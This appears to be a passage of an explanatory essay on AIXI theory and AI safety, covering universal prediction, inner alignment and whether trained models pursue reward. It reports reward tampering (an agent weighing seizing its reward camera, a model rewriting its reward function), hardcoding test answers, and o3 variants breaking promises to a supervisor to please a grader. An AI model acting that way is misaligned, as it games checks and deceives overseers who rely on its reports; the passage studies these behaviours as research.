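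Wyeth considers this a fairly accurate picture of modern AI. A pretrained language model outputs probabilities, its internal workings are mostly obscure, and developers then train it on rewards. AI systems contribute to their own improvement mainly by speeding up software engineering. MIRI's older work concerned agents that rewrite themselves and need to prove they can trust the result, and Wyeth thinks this problem has become less relevant.

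Unlike AIXI, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no separate search over plans that developers can inspect. Wyeth acknowledges this and suggests using AIXI partly as a list of features that future methods might provide, such as an accessible predictive model or built-in caution about unfamiliar situations.

### The convergence claim

In its founding statement of July 2026, AIXI Labs claims that reinforcement learners that keep learning over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. It says the claim "needs to be made more rigorous" and that it is unsure how, or how closely, such systems would approach AIXI. Its open questions include how agents should reason about themselves as they improve, and how limits on computation and model size affect a preference for simple hypotheses. For now, its executive director, Wyeth, takes what the statement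 calls a "modest stance", that no model simpler than AIXI can express what makes a superintelligence hard to align.

The statement also explains why AIXI Labs does not begin with a more practical theory. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment has none of the traps that make a powerful agent dangerous. Theories of provably efficient algorithms cover too little, because successful AI relies on learned shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case. Researchers who wanted to base a safety theory on such algorithms would practically have to replace deep learning.

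In reply to the convergence claim, the reader who argued for assistance games said that theorists can probably define a series of ever more powerful learners that approaches AIXI, but that the systems companies train won't necessarily approach it too. Companies have settled on pretraining followed by episodic reinforcement learning, in which each reward covers one limited task. People can judge a single task fairly easily, and pretraining on human text makes it easier to predict how a system will behave elsewhere. Because this method is a good way for developers to communicate what they want, the reader expects companies to keep it unless a replacement is equally good for that purpose.

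The earlier magic box example shows why episode length matters. The agent gave up at most 0.6 to test whether it could seize its reward signal, and it expected to gain 0.004 for each remaining cycle, so the test was worthwhile only with more than about 150 cycles left. An agent that cared only about its reward in a 100-cycle episode would leave the camera alone. Short episodes don't remove the danger entirely, because if a system happens to tamper successfully, training will reinforce the tampering.

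Wyeth expects the long-horizon case to arise anyway, because companies want systems that work on tasks for weeks and learn as they go. Current systems do not yet meet the conditions the claim describes. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the practical limitations of today's models.

Another reader asked whether it would be dangerous if AIXI Labs built a working variant of AIXI. Its staff answered that they do not plan to build approximations and would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. They consider language models the best approximation of AIXI so far, and want a theory that explains what these models do.

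### Does pretraining approximate universal prediction?

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on future AI, because extrapolating from today's systems may miss how different a superintelligence could be. They place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single scale, the Legg-Hutter measure. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Nobody can compute a Legg-Hutter score, so the scale is conceptual and doesn't provide measurements.

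They also argue that there might be no fundamental obstacle to reaching superintelligence with current methods. Developers pretrain a language model by minimising its log loss. If the model gives the next symbol a probability of 1/8, its loss is 3 bits, which is also the length of the code needed to store that symbol using the model's predictions. Lower loss therefore means better compression, and Solomonoff's predictor is the theoretical limit of compression. Self-AIXI and AIQI show that an agent can rely mostly on prediction, so a large enough predictor with some planning added might approach a universal agent.

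Genewein and colleagues say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They compare AIXI theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a design for a modern engine, and they acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of recent progress in AI. The argument also doesn't show how close a network of a given size comes to the limit.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, ask why learning from data works at all. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we have seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. Exactly one nineteenth of them map 0 to 0, another nineteenth map 0 to 1, and so on, so the data alone favour no answer. Most people would guess that every number maps to itself. But the function

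$$x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

fits equally well and maps 0 to 9. Past success with simple rules can't justify preferring the first, because predicting which rules will work next is itself a learning problem of the same kind. Every learner therefore needs some preference that doesn't come from data.

Solomonoff's preference for short programs is one candidate, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the universal machine access to a store $q$ of everything the learner already has, such as a snapshot of the web. A program is now short if it is easy to write with the help of $q$. Let $L$ be total log loss on the data $x$, let $M^q$ be Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$, and let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with program $p$. They prove that

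$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le I^q(p:x)+C$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the information about $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ does not, and $C$ depends only on the universal machine. For example, a rival with the results of next year's 100 evenly matched games built in could save about 100 bits, but nobody could write that program today.

For prediction, the theorem gives a good answer to the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary. If a better machine is available, $q$ can contain it. But the theorem guarantees only that no realistic rival predicts much better, not that the predictions are accurate. It also doesn't protect AIXI from a dogmatic prior, because the data never include the results of actions that the prior makes the agent avoid.

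The evidence that real networks have this bias toward simplicity is preliminary. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and others that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible settings behave like much narrower networks. A random setting that fits the data therefore tends to represent a simple function, even though wide networks can represent very complicated ones. However, a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program, and developers do not choose settings at random. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. Their work shows that a network can learn to approximate universal prediction, but not how far ordinary training produces the same result.

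Much of this work comes from the same small group. Hutter and Wyeth co-wrote the June paper, Hutter and Ebtekar co-wrote the September one, and all three run AIXI Labs. Wyeth acknowledges that career incentives may favour a positive view of AIXI. Such incentives may affect judgements about how closely networks resemble the ideal, but not whether the theorems are correct.

### What a trained system pursues

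Even a system that predicts perfectly need not have the same goal as AIXI. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes AIXI as the standard example of an agent with a fixed goal and a separate planner, so that any goal can be combined with any planner. Developers can't insert a goal into a neural network in this way. A reader of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* therefore objected that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal that its training rewards.

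*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

Wyeth answers that AIXI can make a similar mistake, because it has to learn where its rewards come from. If the program "reward comes from the right-hand end" is three bits shorter than "reward comes from the coin", AIXI gives it eight times the weight. If someone then moves the coin to the left, AIXI runs right, receives nothing, discards the wrong program and goes left next time, whereas a network that has stopped learning keeps running right. AIXI therefore closely resembles such a network only when it never tests its mistaken belief, as with a dogmatic prior. Cohen adds that researchers first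 described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but doubts that it is a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

Wyeth considers three ways in which a system trained on reward might pursue something else. Rewards might stop affecting it after training. It might start to treat its reward as just another physical event and stop pursuing it. Or it might always have pursued a stand-in that matched reward until circumstances changed. Wyeth has become less worried about the last two, because developers reward these systems across a very wide range of tasks and conditions. Wyeth asks why a change of date that could alter a system's goal wouldn't also ruin its abilities.

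One answer is that a system with false beliefs about physics will fail at almost anything it tries, so those beliefs tend to get corrected, while a system with the wrong goal can remain perfectly competent. The agent in the coin game, for example, still ran well. Wyeth is not certain either, and says that AIXI encourages people to think more about how to control a system than about how to give it good values.

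Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The usual training methods for language models use reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it, and the model need not learn to pursue reward itself. Turner called an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. AIXI fits this definition, but Turner argued that trained systems generally would not.

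In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner defends this view against the evidence that language models cheat. Most cheating involves faking a solution to a task, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. Seizing the reward mechanism seems to be much rarer. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to rewrite its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. A commenter suggested an intermediate view, that the goal of models such as OpenAI's o3 is to "solve the task", where solving it means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend.

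These motives are hard to distinguish because they can produce the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader, the process that assigns its reward, by training the model on documents that describe the grader's preferences. They then checked whether its behaviour changed to match. An agent like AIXI would follow whichever preferences the documents described.

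Researchers studied versions of o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards task completion. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, the model broke the promise 9 percent of the time and usually left the task unfinished. A model that pursued only task completion would have broken the promise in both cases. The tendency to do what the grader was said to reward generally increased during training.

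This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a system more like AIXI in what it pursues. But o3's versions were siding with a grader, which is a much smaller step than seizing control of the reward signal. The test also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake, because a model that pleased the grader only to prevent training from changing some other goal could behave identically.
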